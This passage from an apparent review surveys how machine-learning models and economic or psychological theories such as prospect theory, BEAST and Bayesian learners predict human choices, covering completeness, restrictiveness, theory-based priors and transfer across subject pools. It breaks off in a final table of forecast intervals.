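The networks learned curves with much the same basic shapes as the older theories had proposed. The expected-utility network, which had no shape imposed on its utility curve, learned one where additional money mattered less and less and gains and losses counted differently. The learned probability-weighting curve also overweighted low and middling probabilities, although by much less than most applications of prospect theory assume.

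### What the older theories missed

The context-dependent network's lead implies that the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. To find out which information mattered, Peterson and colleagues returned to the multiply-and-add form and let the utility curve vary with different parts of the choice. Making it depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only a little. Making it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them a great deal, and adding the probabilities helped little more. Letting both the utility and probability-weighting curves depend on all of this information did not improve predictions further, probably because that model had twice as many parameters as the unconstrained network.

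Many published theories already include some form of context. Peterson and colleagues tested 21 other existing theories, and none outperformed prospect theory on this dataset.

Their own proposal, the mixture of theories, has two utility curves and two weighting curves. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how much weight each curve gets. After training, one utility curve treated gains and losses alike and the other showed loss aversion, while one weighting curve left probabilities unchanged and the other inflated small ones. The largest and smallest payoffs and their variability best predicted which utility curve the model used. The mixture matched the unconstrained network on new problems and needed less data to do so. The right structure therefore still helped with 9,000 problems to learn from.

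When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble, whatever the sizes of the outcomes. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that choices in such problems tended towards fifty-fifty throughout Choices13k, so part of what the model learned may be peculiar to that dataset.

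### Games against another person

In a game, a player has to predict what someone else will do before choosing. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. Each participant was assigned 20 games, each against a new opponent, and learned nothing about the results until the end, so the data show how people play a game they have never seen. The following invented game shows how the theories differ.

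| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | Player 20, opponent 20 | Player 30, opponent 6 |
| Player picks B | Player 40, opponent 12 | Player 8, opponent 10 |

A "level-1" player treats the opponent as equally likely to pick either option. She expects an average of 25 from A and 24 from B, so she picks A. A level-2 player assumes the opponent reasons at level 1. Such an opponent would expect 16 from C and 8 from D and pick C, so the level-2 player picks B and gets 40. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, is also B and C.

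Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into predictions using the Boltzmann rule and an adjustable level of risk aversion. They scored each theory by the share of a neural network's improvement over random guessing that it achieved. The Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A noisy, risk-averse level-1 player scored 82%, even though she ignores her opponent's payoffs.

The plain network predicted best, but a hybrid almost matched it. Zhu and colleagues kept the formulas of the level-2 model and let small networks set its noise parameters separately for each game, which raised the score to 96%. Letting the depth of reasoning vary between games as well raised it only to 97%. The fixed theories mainly lacked variation in how reliably people act on their reasoning. The parameter β, which is higher when choices are less noisy, averaged 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices she expected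 from her opponent, so players in the fitted model expect other people to be much more erratic than they are themselves.

Zhu and colleagues looked for features that predicted the noise, to see what makes a game hard. These included the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how difficult the trade-offs between options were, how much the payoffs varied, and how unequal they were between the players. They combined the features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure they had chosen well (0.24). Both correlations support the idea that noise reflects difficulty, but the index accounts for only about 6% of the variation in either response time or confidence.

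The scores also depend on which games the researchers included. They generated payoffs at random between 1 and 50, excluded games whose only equilibria require players to choose at random, and removed some of the many games in which one option is better whatever the opponent does (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024, the paper's preprint).

### Completeness and restrictiveness

The score that Zhu and colleagues used is a version of completeness, which Fudenberg, Kleinberg and co-authors introduced in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). It compares a theory with a naive baseline and with the noise ceiling:

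$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{theory}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

In Nagata's study, for example, the students stated what sure amount they would accept instead of each of 28 gambles. Predicting the expected value gave a squared error of 19.85, cumulative prospect theory gave 15.87, and a random forest, a black-box model that averages many decision trees, gave 14.81. If the forest is as good as any model can be, prospect theory achieves 3.98 of the possible 5.04 reduction in error, so its completeness is about 79%. Most of its raw error is disagreement between people, which no model could predict from the gambles alone.

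The best possible error is easy to estimate when many people answer each problem, because a table of the average answer to each problem predicts as well as any model can. Otherwise researchers use the error of a flexible learner as the estimate, and an undertrained learner makes a theory look more complete than it is. A theory also becomes less complete if the models it is compared with can use each respondent's identity, since that lowers the best possible error.

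Liang (2025) collects results from several such contests in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Economic models captured nearly all the predictable variation in how people value gambles with two or three outcomes and in average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They captured far less of it for gambles with unknown probabilities, first-time play in games, and the wide range of gambles in Choices13k. Liang considers it an open question what distinguishes the problems where economic models do well from those where they do poorly.

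A theory can also be nearly complete because it would fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting theories to invented data. For 50 gambles, they generate random answers subject only to minimal good sense, such as preferring more money to less. They then find the parameters with which the theory comes closest. Restrictiveness is the error that remains, relative to the naive model's error. In the form that Liang describes, it is

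$$r = \frac{\text{average error of the theory's best fit to random data}}{\text{average error of the naive model on the same data}}$$

A score of 0 means the theory can imitate any pattern, and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the naive model. According to Liang, a popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome gambles. It has three free parameters, or four by another count in the 2020 paper, and these are enough to remove most of the error on randomly generated answers. Its excellent fit to real answers is therefore weak evidence that it describes how people think. A version with only the two weighting parameters predicts real answers almost as well and rules out considerably more patterns.

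The results were different for theories of how people play games. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes a mixture of players at different depths of reasoning, fitted real data much better than it fitted most invented data, which it fitted badly, so it had captured something specific to people. The noisy level-1 model was even more restrictive and fitted real play better. Both models have the same number of parameters, so counting parameters is a poor way to measure how much a theory assumes.

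Restrictiveness also depends on the task. As gambles gain more outcomes, prospect theory uses the same few parameters to value many more combinations, so it rules out more. Choices13k is therefore a harder test of the theory than the two-outcome gambles on which it did so well. A more recent proposal, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), partly combines the two measures. It spreads weight over a theory's possible parameter settings instead of judging only the best one, so a theory scores lower if many of its settings fit badly.

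### Using the network's lead to improve the theory

Suppose 20 people face a choice problem, 65% pick the first gamble, and a theory predicts 50%. With so few people, chance could easily produce the 15-point gap. A researcher who tried to explain every such gap would mostly be explaining noise. But if a network trained on thousands of other problems predicts 64% here, the gap is probably systematic, and the theory is missing something.

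Agrawal and colleagues formalised scientific regret minimisation in 2020. The method uses the gap between a neural network's prediction and a theory's, case by case, to find where the theory can improve (Oh and Gobet, 2026). Oh and Gobet's paper, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reports an application to a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. A network trained on 82.8 million moves revealed systematic failures in a model of how people search for moves, which the raw data alone had not shown.

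Peterson and colleagues arrived at the mixture of theories in a similar way. They compared the unconstrained network with a classic theory and found that the two differed most on choices where one option was better in every outcome, and on choices between a likely loss and high uncertainty. They therefore supposed that people switch strategies between problems.

Liang describes two further cases. In 2019 Fudenberg and Liang examined the games that a black-box model predicted correctly and the level-1 model did not, and found that people had played each one as if they disliked risk. With risk aversion added, the level-1 model predicted the existing data as well as the black-box model did, and it continued to predict well in new games. In 2022 Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita found that a leading theory of how players learn over repeated rounds was only about 30% complete. They examined the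 neural network's most important inputs and found that players mentally sorted their options into two classes and avoided repeating a class they had just used. Adding this behaviour to the theory made it predict as well as the best black-box model.

The method finds only regularities that the network has learned, and a person still has to recognise what the difficult cases have in common. When it works, the improved theory predicts as well as the network with far fewer parameters, so the network is no longer needed.

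### Tests on more of the same

In all these contests, the test problems resembled the training problems. Peterson and colleagues held out problems from the same collection, and their replication used 1,000 more of the same type. Zhu and colleagues generated their 500 additional games with the same procedure as the original ones. Nagata's test was the narrowest because it used only 28 gambles and split the answers at random. Every test gamble was almost certainly in the training data too, so the forest could return the average answer for that gamble. That would explain why three tree-based methods all had an error of exactly 14.81.

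Success on such a test is weak evidence of which model would do better if the stakes were a hundred times larger. In the transfer tests by Andrews and colleagues, the black-box models lost their advantage when the gambles changed.

A familiar test set can favour theories too. The level-1 model predicted play in existing laboratory games very well, but experimenters had chosen those games to study. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to generate games that the model was likely to get wrong, and when people played them, the model did predict badly. Their choices still followed consistent patterns, which another model explained better.

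Liang adds that economists want a theory to work across different kinds of problem, which a score on one task cannot measure. Risk aversion was first used to explain gambling and insurance, but it also improved predictions of play in games. The network trained on Choices13k cannot take a game as input.

### Do the networks win because people differ?

A theory fitted to a whole group treats it as a single average person, who may not resemble anybody in it. Suppose half of a group weigh gains and losses equally, the other half weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily, and nobody makes mistakes. Offered an even chance of winning €20 or losing €15, the first half accept and the second half refuse, and they do the same if the possible loss is €12. A single person who weighs losses 1.33 times as heavily as gains would be undecided about the first gamble, matching the 50% who accept it, but would definitely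 take the second. A network fitted to the group's choices can learn that 50% accept each gamble, so it predicts those choices better than the theory does, even though every member of the group follows the theory exactly.

Nagata argues that differences between people, rather than a failure of economic models, explain the gains from machine learning. With only the gambles as input, the best black-box model had a squared error 7% lower than that of prospect theory. A network that also took the student's identity as input had an error of 10.28, 35% lower than that of a similar network without this information.

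This is good evidence that people differ a great deal, but it doesn't show that prospect theory would catch up if each person had their own parameters. Technical difficulties kept Nagata from estimating that model. The closest version tested combined a simpler theory with the student's identity and reached only 14.93. But it used the same weighting curve for everyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a theory fitted separately to each person would perform.

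Peterson and colleagues came closer to the right test by adjusting both the mixture of theories and the best standard form of prospect theory to individual participants. The mixture's average squared error on new decisions was 0.058, about 8% lower than prospect theory's 0.063. Since the mixture still did better when each person had their own parameters, differences between people cannot account for its whole lead.

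The same question applies to the matrix games, because Zhu and colleagues also fitted their model to the choices of groups. If half the players reason one step ahead and pick A, and the other half reason two steps ahead and pick B, the group's choices will look random. The fitted noise would be high in that game, although no individual was unsure. People took longer to respond and were less confident in complex games, which suggests that at least some of the noise is real hesitation. To separate hesitation from disagreement, researchers would need to give the same person the same game more than once.

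## Experiments that add or remove the prior in the same model

Prospect theory and a neural network differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the theory itself contributes. Researchers can measure that by training the same model twice, once with the theory and once without it.

### Pretraining on a theory's choices

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), the psychological model from the Choices13k contest. In BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

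$$(\text{BEV}_A - \text{BEV}_B) + (\text{ST}_A - \text{ST}_B) + e > 0$$

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and $e$ is random noise. ST is the value given by four mental shortcuts: assuming the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, noticing only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret. For an even chance of winning €20 or losing €15, a person's best estimate is a gain of €2.50, which favours accepting, but the worst-case shortcut gives a loss of €15, which favours refusing. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST captures 14 well-documented anomalies in people's choices.

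Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 choice problems and calculated BEAST's prediction for each. They trained a network on those predictions until it imitated BEAST, then continued training it on human choices. In this second stage they changed the weights in very small steps, so the network kept most of what it had learned from BEAST, which therefore acts as a soft prior.

They then trained networks of the same design on different amounts of data from Choices13k, with and without the pretraining. With about 100 problems, pretraining cut the squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all 10,400, it cut the error from 0.00947 to 0.00945.

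| Human problems used for training (approximate) | Reduction in squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 420 | 0.006 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

The benefit shrank as the human data grew, as expected of a soft prior. The pretrained network trained on only 420 problems had a lower error (0.0138) than a random forest trained on the full set (0.0141). It also needed fewer passes through the data.

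The test favoured the prior because Bourgin and colleagues drew the human problems from the same synthetic collection they had used for pretraining, so the network had already been trained on BEAST's answers to problems of this kind. The experiment doesn't measure how much the prior helps with unfamiliar gambles.

The method also worked on data from two public prediction contests. In the 2015 contest, which supplied fewer than 100 problems for training, an ordinary network had a squared error of 0.074, BEAST alone had 0.0099, and the pretrained network had 0.0053. On the 2018 data, the pretrained network's error of 0.0048 was 31% below BEAST's and 16% below the winning entry's. However, small differences between contest entries may be due to luck, because BEAST's error varied widely when Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew 210 problems from Choices13k.

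### The theory as an input

A modeller can also give the learner the theory's predictions as extra inputs, without changing its starting point. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest, whose winning entry did this. Entrants had 210 problems for training and predicted the share of people choosing each gamble in 60 new ones.

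The winner, now known as BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Its 38 inputs include the payoffs and probabilities, 13 features based on the mechanisms that BEAST assumes, and BEAST's own prediction.

Plonsky and colleagues scored the entries by their equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choices as well as the model does. BEAST-GB won with 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20. In this contest, theory contributed much more to predictive accuracy than machine learning did.

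After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues removed parts of the theory and retrained the model. Removing either BEAST's prediction or the 13 features increased the error, sometimes by a lot, and the same happened when they replaced boosting with a random forest. When they repeated the procedure on two datasets of games in which players take turns, the full hybrid again beat both the theory alone and the hybrids with only one of the two kinds of input.

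Bourgin and colleagues wondered whether a simpler theory, such as prospect theory, would make an equally good prior. Plonsky and colleagues partly answered this question by testing theories as inputs. They gave a random forest the description of each gamble and one theory's prediction, trained it on 182 problems and tested it on 48.

| Theory | Squared error alone | Squared error as an input to a forest |
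|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

Decision by sampling and the priority heuristic are two other psychological theories of choice. The forest improved on every theory it was given, but its final error still depended on the theory. It mostly made up for the lack of noise in the third row, because 182 problems are enough to learn roughly how consistent people are, but it could not close the gap between prospect theory and BEAST with so few problems.

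A theory's predictions can be useful in a random forest even when they are far off. Plonsky and colleagues point out that flipping each of BEAST's predictions, for example from 0.7 to 0.3, would make no difference, because the trees use the predictions only to sort problems into groups. The predictions have to separate problems in which people behave differently, and the forest then learns the right value for each group from the human data.

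The comparison was slightly uneven, because Plonsky and colleagues had fitted BEAST to a larger set of choices, including ones people made after seeing earlier results, but fitted the other theories only to the 182 problems. They argue that BEAST was still at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern the effects of such feedback and the test included none.

BEAST is also further from the rationality assumption than prospect theory is. Researchers using classical theories assume that people understand and believe the stated probabilities, then look for departures from the best choice. BEAST is designed to predict behaviour even when people don't trust the description. The most useful prior in this comparison was therefore structured, but it wasn't the closest to rational choice.

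The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), tests BEAST-GB on two large datasets. BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental contexts it had not been trained on, it also did better than generalising directly from people's choices in other contexts. BEAST was therefore still useful as an input when data were plentiful, although its benefit as a pretraining source had almost disappeared by 10,400 problems. This may be because further training can overwrite a network's starting weights, while an input stays available. But the two methods also use different learners, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

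### Distilling a Bayesian learner, then tuning it on people

Choosing between gambles requires no learning, but *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) applied pretraining to tasks in which people work out a new concept from a few examples. The method is called Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning (BBT).

The modeller starts with a Bayesian model of an ideal learner. It consists of a set of hypotheses $h$ about the concept, a prior probability for each, and a rule for how likely the examples are under each. After seeing examples $D$, the ideal learner answers a new question $x$ by averaging over the hypotheses:

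$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D)$$

This sum is often far too long to compute. Distillation avoids computing it by training a network on made-up tasks. For each task, a computer picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior, generates examples that fit it, and trains the network to answer a further question about the same hypothesis. The network is never given the hypothesis itself. Over 100,000 or more tasks, it does best by giving the answers that the sum would give.

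In behavioural tuning, the modeller continues training the network on people's answers instead of correct ones. Every 100 steps, Lake and colleagues measured how well the network predicted a separate validation set, and they kept the version that did best. The data therefore determine how far the network moves from the ideal learner. After tuning, the network's weights stay fixed, and it learns each new concept only from the examples in its input. All four of their studies used the same network design, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 30 million parameters.

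Their first study used the number game, devised by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden program has produced, and judge whether it would also produce others. Tenenbaum's Bayesian model has 5,084 hypotheses, including even numbers, multiples, powers and intervals. It assumes that the program is equally likely to produce any number it allows, so narrow hypotheses that fit the examples gain support faster than broad ones. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the hypothesis "multiples of 10", which allows 10 numbers, gains 5⁴ = 625 times as much support as "even numbers", which allows 50.

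Lake and colleagues used people's judgements about 255 sets of example numbers. They tuned the network on 178 sets, used 26 to decide when to stop tuning, and tested it on the other 51. The table compares each model's probability of "yes" with the share of people who answered "yes", over all 100 numbers for each test set.

| Model | Correlation with people | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
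| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network with distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network with human data only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network with both (BBT) | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The distilled network's answers had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model it imitated. BBT predicted people better than either stage did alone.

Fitting human data could have produced part of the improvement without a neural network. To check, Lake and colleagues fitted the Bayesian model to the same 178 sets. Giving each hypothesis its own prior probability hardly helped, with a correlation of 0.67. When they also dropped the assumption that the program is equally likely to pick any allowed number, the correlation rose to 0.78. This version, with 518,569 parameters, achieved about 82% of BBT's log-likelihood gain over the original Bayesian model. Most of the gain therefore came from relaxing that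 assumption, and the rest came from the neural network.

The test set 66 and 78 shows what was wrong with the assumption. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a high probability, 0.53, because only 16 numbers fit it. It gives "even numbers" only 0.05. People largely overlooked multiples of 6 or found them less convincing, and BBT's answers were consistent with a probability of 0.46 for even numbers. BBT's answers also partly reflected "ending in 6", which a Bayesian model rules out if it requires every example to fit the hypothesis, because 78 does not end in 6.

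### Better ranking, worse probabilities

The network trained only on human data had a lower correlation with people's answers than the Bayesian model, but also a smaller error. Correlation measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with people's, not whether they are too high, too low or too extreme. Root-mean-square error increases in all three cases. In the following invented example, a confident model and a cautious one predict how many people will answer "yes" for three numbers.

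| | First number | Second number | Third number | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | |
| Confident model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Cautious model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The confident model ranks all the numbers correctly but exaggerates the differences between them, so it is further from people's answers than the cautious model, which gets the first two in the wrong order.

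The published figures imply that the Bayesian model had a similar fault. Shifting and stretching a model's answers to fit people's as well as possible leaves an error of $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation and $s$ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The model's original error can't be smaller than this. The network with human data only had $r$ = 0.54 and an error of 0.221, so $s$ is at most about 0.263. For the Bayesian model, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is about 0.75, so its error after the best shift and stretch would be at most about 0.20, which is lower than the network's. The Bayesian model's answers contained more information about which numbers people would accept, but its probabilities were badly scaled.

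Given the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.89 to "multiples of 8", which left little chance for a number such as 18. People's answers also fitted "ending in 8" and "even numbers", both of which include 18. The Bayesian model is better for predicting which numbers people will find most plausible, but the network is better for predicting the share of people who will say "yes", unless the forecaster can rescale the Bayesian model first.

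### Logical rules, categories and invented instructions

Lake and colleagues ran the same comparison in three other tasks. The table gives the total log-likelihood of people's answers in each test set. The totals are comparable only within a row, because the test sets differ in size.

| Task | Bayesian model | Distillation only | Human data only | Both (BBT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
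| Logical rules | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Invented instructions | not computed | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

In the task with logical rules, people had to work out which objects were "wudsy". The 108 possible rules ranged from "blue or a circle" to "the largest blue object in the set", and people classified 78% of objects correctly. Behavioural tuning moved the network towards simpler rules than the ideal learner used. For example, when the rule was the largest blue object, people and the tuned network partly accepted other blue objects too. Most of the test used rules that also appeared in the tuning data, but tuning also improved predictions for 11 rules that didn't.

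In the category task, 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87 sorted objects by shape, colour and size. They had to remember earlier objects, which were no longer visible. BBT reproduced how people improved with practice and the gap between the age groups, but it overestimated accuracy for both the younger group (87% simulated, 79% actual) and the older group (78% simulated, 66% actual). A network tuned on an earlier experiment predicted this one almost as well as a network tuned on this one.

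In the last task, people learned an invented language from 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax blicket zup" meant red, yellow, red. Lake and colleagues tuned the network on 166 people and tested it on 23 others, who learned a different set of rules. About 81% of these 23 people's answers followed the rules, and 24% of their errors came from treating every word as a single colour. The same mistake made up 10% of the distilled network's errors and 44% of BBT's, so tuning gave BBT the bias but made it stronger than it is in people. BBT still predicted people slightly better than an earlier network whose designers had built such biases in by hand.

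These results show that the first stage helps, but not which part of it helps. A network with 30 million parameters trained only on a few hundred people's answers has to learn from them both how the task works and how people approach it. Distillation supplies both the logic of the task and the assumption that people reason like ideal learners. In informal trials, Lake and colleagues found that distillation tended to work better with broad priors and little noise, perhaps because the network then learned the logic first and people's mistakes later. They suggest distilling competing Bayesian models and tuning each in the same way, which would test how much the particular prior matters. They also say that a very large behavioural dataset can make distillation unnecessary.

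Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, compare two priors without tuning on human data. They trained two networks to infer the relationship between two quantities from examples. They trained one on relationships drawn from a hand-crafted prior from earlier research, and the other on about 10,000 problems that a language model had written to resemble everyday ones, such as predicting weight from calories. About three-quarters of the relationships in these problems were linear, mostly with positive slopes.

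Both networks then received the same scatter plots as participants in an earlier experiment, who had drawn the curve they thought lay behind the points. Within the range of the data, the network with the everyday prior had a mean squared error of 0.017 against people's curves, compared with 0.026 for the other. Beyond that range, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042. The content of the prior therefore affected how well the networks predicted people's curves, and the effect was larger outside the data. Both networks learned to answer correctly given their practice problems, so the better predictions came from a different assumption about which problems are common, not from a weaker assumption of rationality. However, the language model learned from text that people wrote, so its problems may reflect people's expectations as well as the world itself.

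### Starting from optimal play

A model of people can also start from an optimal player. *Optimal Behavior Prior* tests this in the cooking game Overcooked, assuming that people's behaviour is closer to optimal than to random. An agent first learns to play well with copies of itself in a very wide range of small kitchens. A behaviour-cloning network then starts from that agent's weights and trains on recorded human play, so it only has to learn how people fall short of optimal play.

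The recordings came from a simulated player, one game in each of 40 kitchens. The experiment compared clones that started from random weights with clones that started from optimal play, testing both in five new kitchens. The clones that started from random weights never delivered a soup, so they earned no reward. Those that started from optimal play delivered soups and earned rewards much closer to the simulated player's.

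It did not predict individual moves any better. The measure here is the average negative log-likelihood per move, for which lower is better.

| Clone | New kitchens | Kitchens used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| Optimal starting weights | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Optimal starting weights, only the last layer retrained | 1.61 | not tested |

The simulated player waited about half the time. A forecast that gave waiting a 50% chance and each of the other five actions 10%, regardless of the kitchen, would score about 1.50, better than all three clones in new kitchens. The clone without the prior kept its score low mainly by overestimating how often the player would wait. The prior made the clone competent at the game, which is different from making it good at predicting the player's next move.

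Competence was still useful for training a partner. Agents that trained with the clones based on optimal play earned the most with the simulated player in almost every new kitchen, though sometimes by small margins. An agent that trained with the clone without the prior did worse than one that trained only with copies of itself.

The paper describes the saving in data as vast, but it used only one amount of data for each comparison, so it doesn't measure how many recordings the prior replaces. The simulated player also suited the prior because, apart from its pauses, it planned sensible moves, whereas real players also take odd routes and misjudge what their partner will do. Preliminary trials with two noisier simulated players gave similar results, but no real people took part.

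### People as short programs

A prior can also describe people as following routines, without any goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person at a crossing. An observer can predict the person's behaviour with the rule "wait for the green light, then go" without knowing where the person is heading. The paper's method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain a person's recorded moves.

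ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. Each program outputs one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-ε$ and divides $ε$ equally among the others, so a few mismatches don't rule a program out. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the program's chosen action has a probability of 0.9 and every other action 0.02. Each additional correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 45. If one program matches 18 of 20 moves and another matches 16, the first has about 2,000 times the weight of the second, if they started with equal weights. The forecast averages the predictions of the programs with the most weight.

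Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where players walk around walls and carry coloured blocks. Ten participants acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid. ROTE predicted their moves more accurately than behaviour cloning, a language model that predicted moves directly, and an inverse planner that inferred goals and beliefs. Overall, it was about as accurate as 25 other people who made the same predictions. ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines, such as walking in an L-shape, and worse on goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. Because the experimenters had asked participants to follow routines, the test favoured a method built on the assumption that people follow them.

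Jha and colleagues varied the strength of the prior by changing how strictly the programs had to take the form of a finite state machine. A finite state machine is a set of modes with rules for switching between them, such as patrolling until an intruder appears and then chasing it. The loosest version suggested this form to the language model without examples. An intermediate version defined the modes explicitly but left the rest of the code open. The strictest version had the language model describe a state machine in words and then translate it into code.

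| Whose behaviour | Effect of stricter structure |
|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid world | The strictest version was as accurate as the others |
| People acting out routines in the grid world | The intermediate version was the most accurate |
| Language-model agents doing household tasks | The strictest version was significantly less accurate than open-ended code |

The scripted agents were finite state machines, so the strictest assumption was correct for them. It still didn't improve accuracy, although Jha and colleagues note that it can save computation. People followed the same routines with their own variations. Some structure helped in predicting them, but too much made it impossible to account for those variations.

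The household agents had to find objects in a simulated home and clean or tidy them, while seeing only part of the home. A short list of modes captures their behaviour poorly because what they did next depended on what they had found so far. Simplifying the observations caused a similar problem. When Jha and colleagues had the language model summarise each scene in words before writing the code, accuracy hardly changed in the grid world but fell significantly in the household, probably because the summaries left out details that the agents were responding to. Jha and colleagues suggest that methods based on inferring goals might suit such tasks better, but in their tests the inverse planner predicted the household agents less accurately than ROTE's loosely structured programs did.

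## Tests on people and problems unlike the training data

An insurer might know what people in Illinois would pay for one set of gambles and want to predict what people in California would pay for another. The prediction contests give little guidance on which model to use, because most of them tested models on problems like those in the training data. Black-box models usually predict best in such contests, but they did not when Andrews and colleagues tested models on new groups of people.

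### Forty-four groups and four models

The data came from 14 experimental papers in which participants named the sure amount that was worth as much to them as a gamble with two possible prizes. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent. Andrews and colleagues divided the participants into 44 subject pools, 30 of which came from a single study of risk preferences in different countries. The pools supplied between 72 and 8,906 answers each. Some pools valued only one or two different gambles, and one valued 66.

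Two of the four models were economic theories. The version of expected utility theory had one parameter, for how strongly people dislike risk. The version of cumulative prospect theory had four. If a gamble pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, its value is

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The function $v$ raises gains to the power $\alpha$ and losses to the power $\beta$, so these parameters control how quickly each extra dollar matters less. A lower $\gamma$ means less sensitivity to differences between middling probabilities, and a higher $\delta$ gives more weight to $z_1$, the larger of the two amounts. This version has no separate parameter for loss aversion, unlike the one Nagata fitted. Converting the value back into dollars gives the predicted certainty equivalent.

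The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its prediction mainly on the answers to similar gambles. Like the theories, both received only the two prizes and the probability as inputs.

Andrews and colleagues first compared the models within each pool, fitting them to 90% of the answers and predicting the rest. Each black box had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility's was 1.21 times that of the random forest.

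### Forecasting the error in a new group

Transfer error is a model's error in one pool after fitting it to another. In a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), Wu points out that a single transfer test can mislead, because a model may predict one new pool well by chance or because the researcher chose a convenient pair. The study therefore fitted each model to each of the 44 pools in turn and tested it on each of the other 43, which gave 1,892 transfer errors per model.

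The study uses these errors to build a forecast interval, a range that should contain the model's error in a new, unstudied pool with a stated probability. The interval covers the middle 90% of the observed errors, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The guaranteed probability is 86% instead of 90% because the observed pairings leave out the new pool. Adding it would make 45 pools and 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairings, of which the researchers have seen 1,892, or 43 out of every 45. If nothing marks the new pool as unusual in advance, the pairing that matters to the forecaster is like a random draw from all 1,980. It has a 43/45 chance of resembling a draw from the observed pairings, and at least 90% of those lie inside the interval. In general, with $n$ pools, $r$ of them used for training, and an upper limit at the quantile $\tau$,

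$$P(\text{error inside the interval}) \ge (2\tau - 1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

This guarantee holds for any model. Collecting more answers from each pool would not shrink the interval to a point, because the pools differ and the forecaster doesn't know which kind of pool comes next.

### The black boxes lose their lead

The table gives the 86% forecast intervals for models trained on one pool. "Compared with the best fit" divides a model's error by the lowest error any of the models has when fitted to the new pool. "Compared with refitting" divides it by the same model's error when fitted to the new pool.

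| Model | Error in dollars | Compared with the best fit | Compared with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
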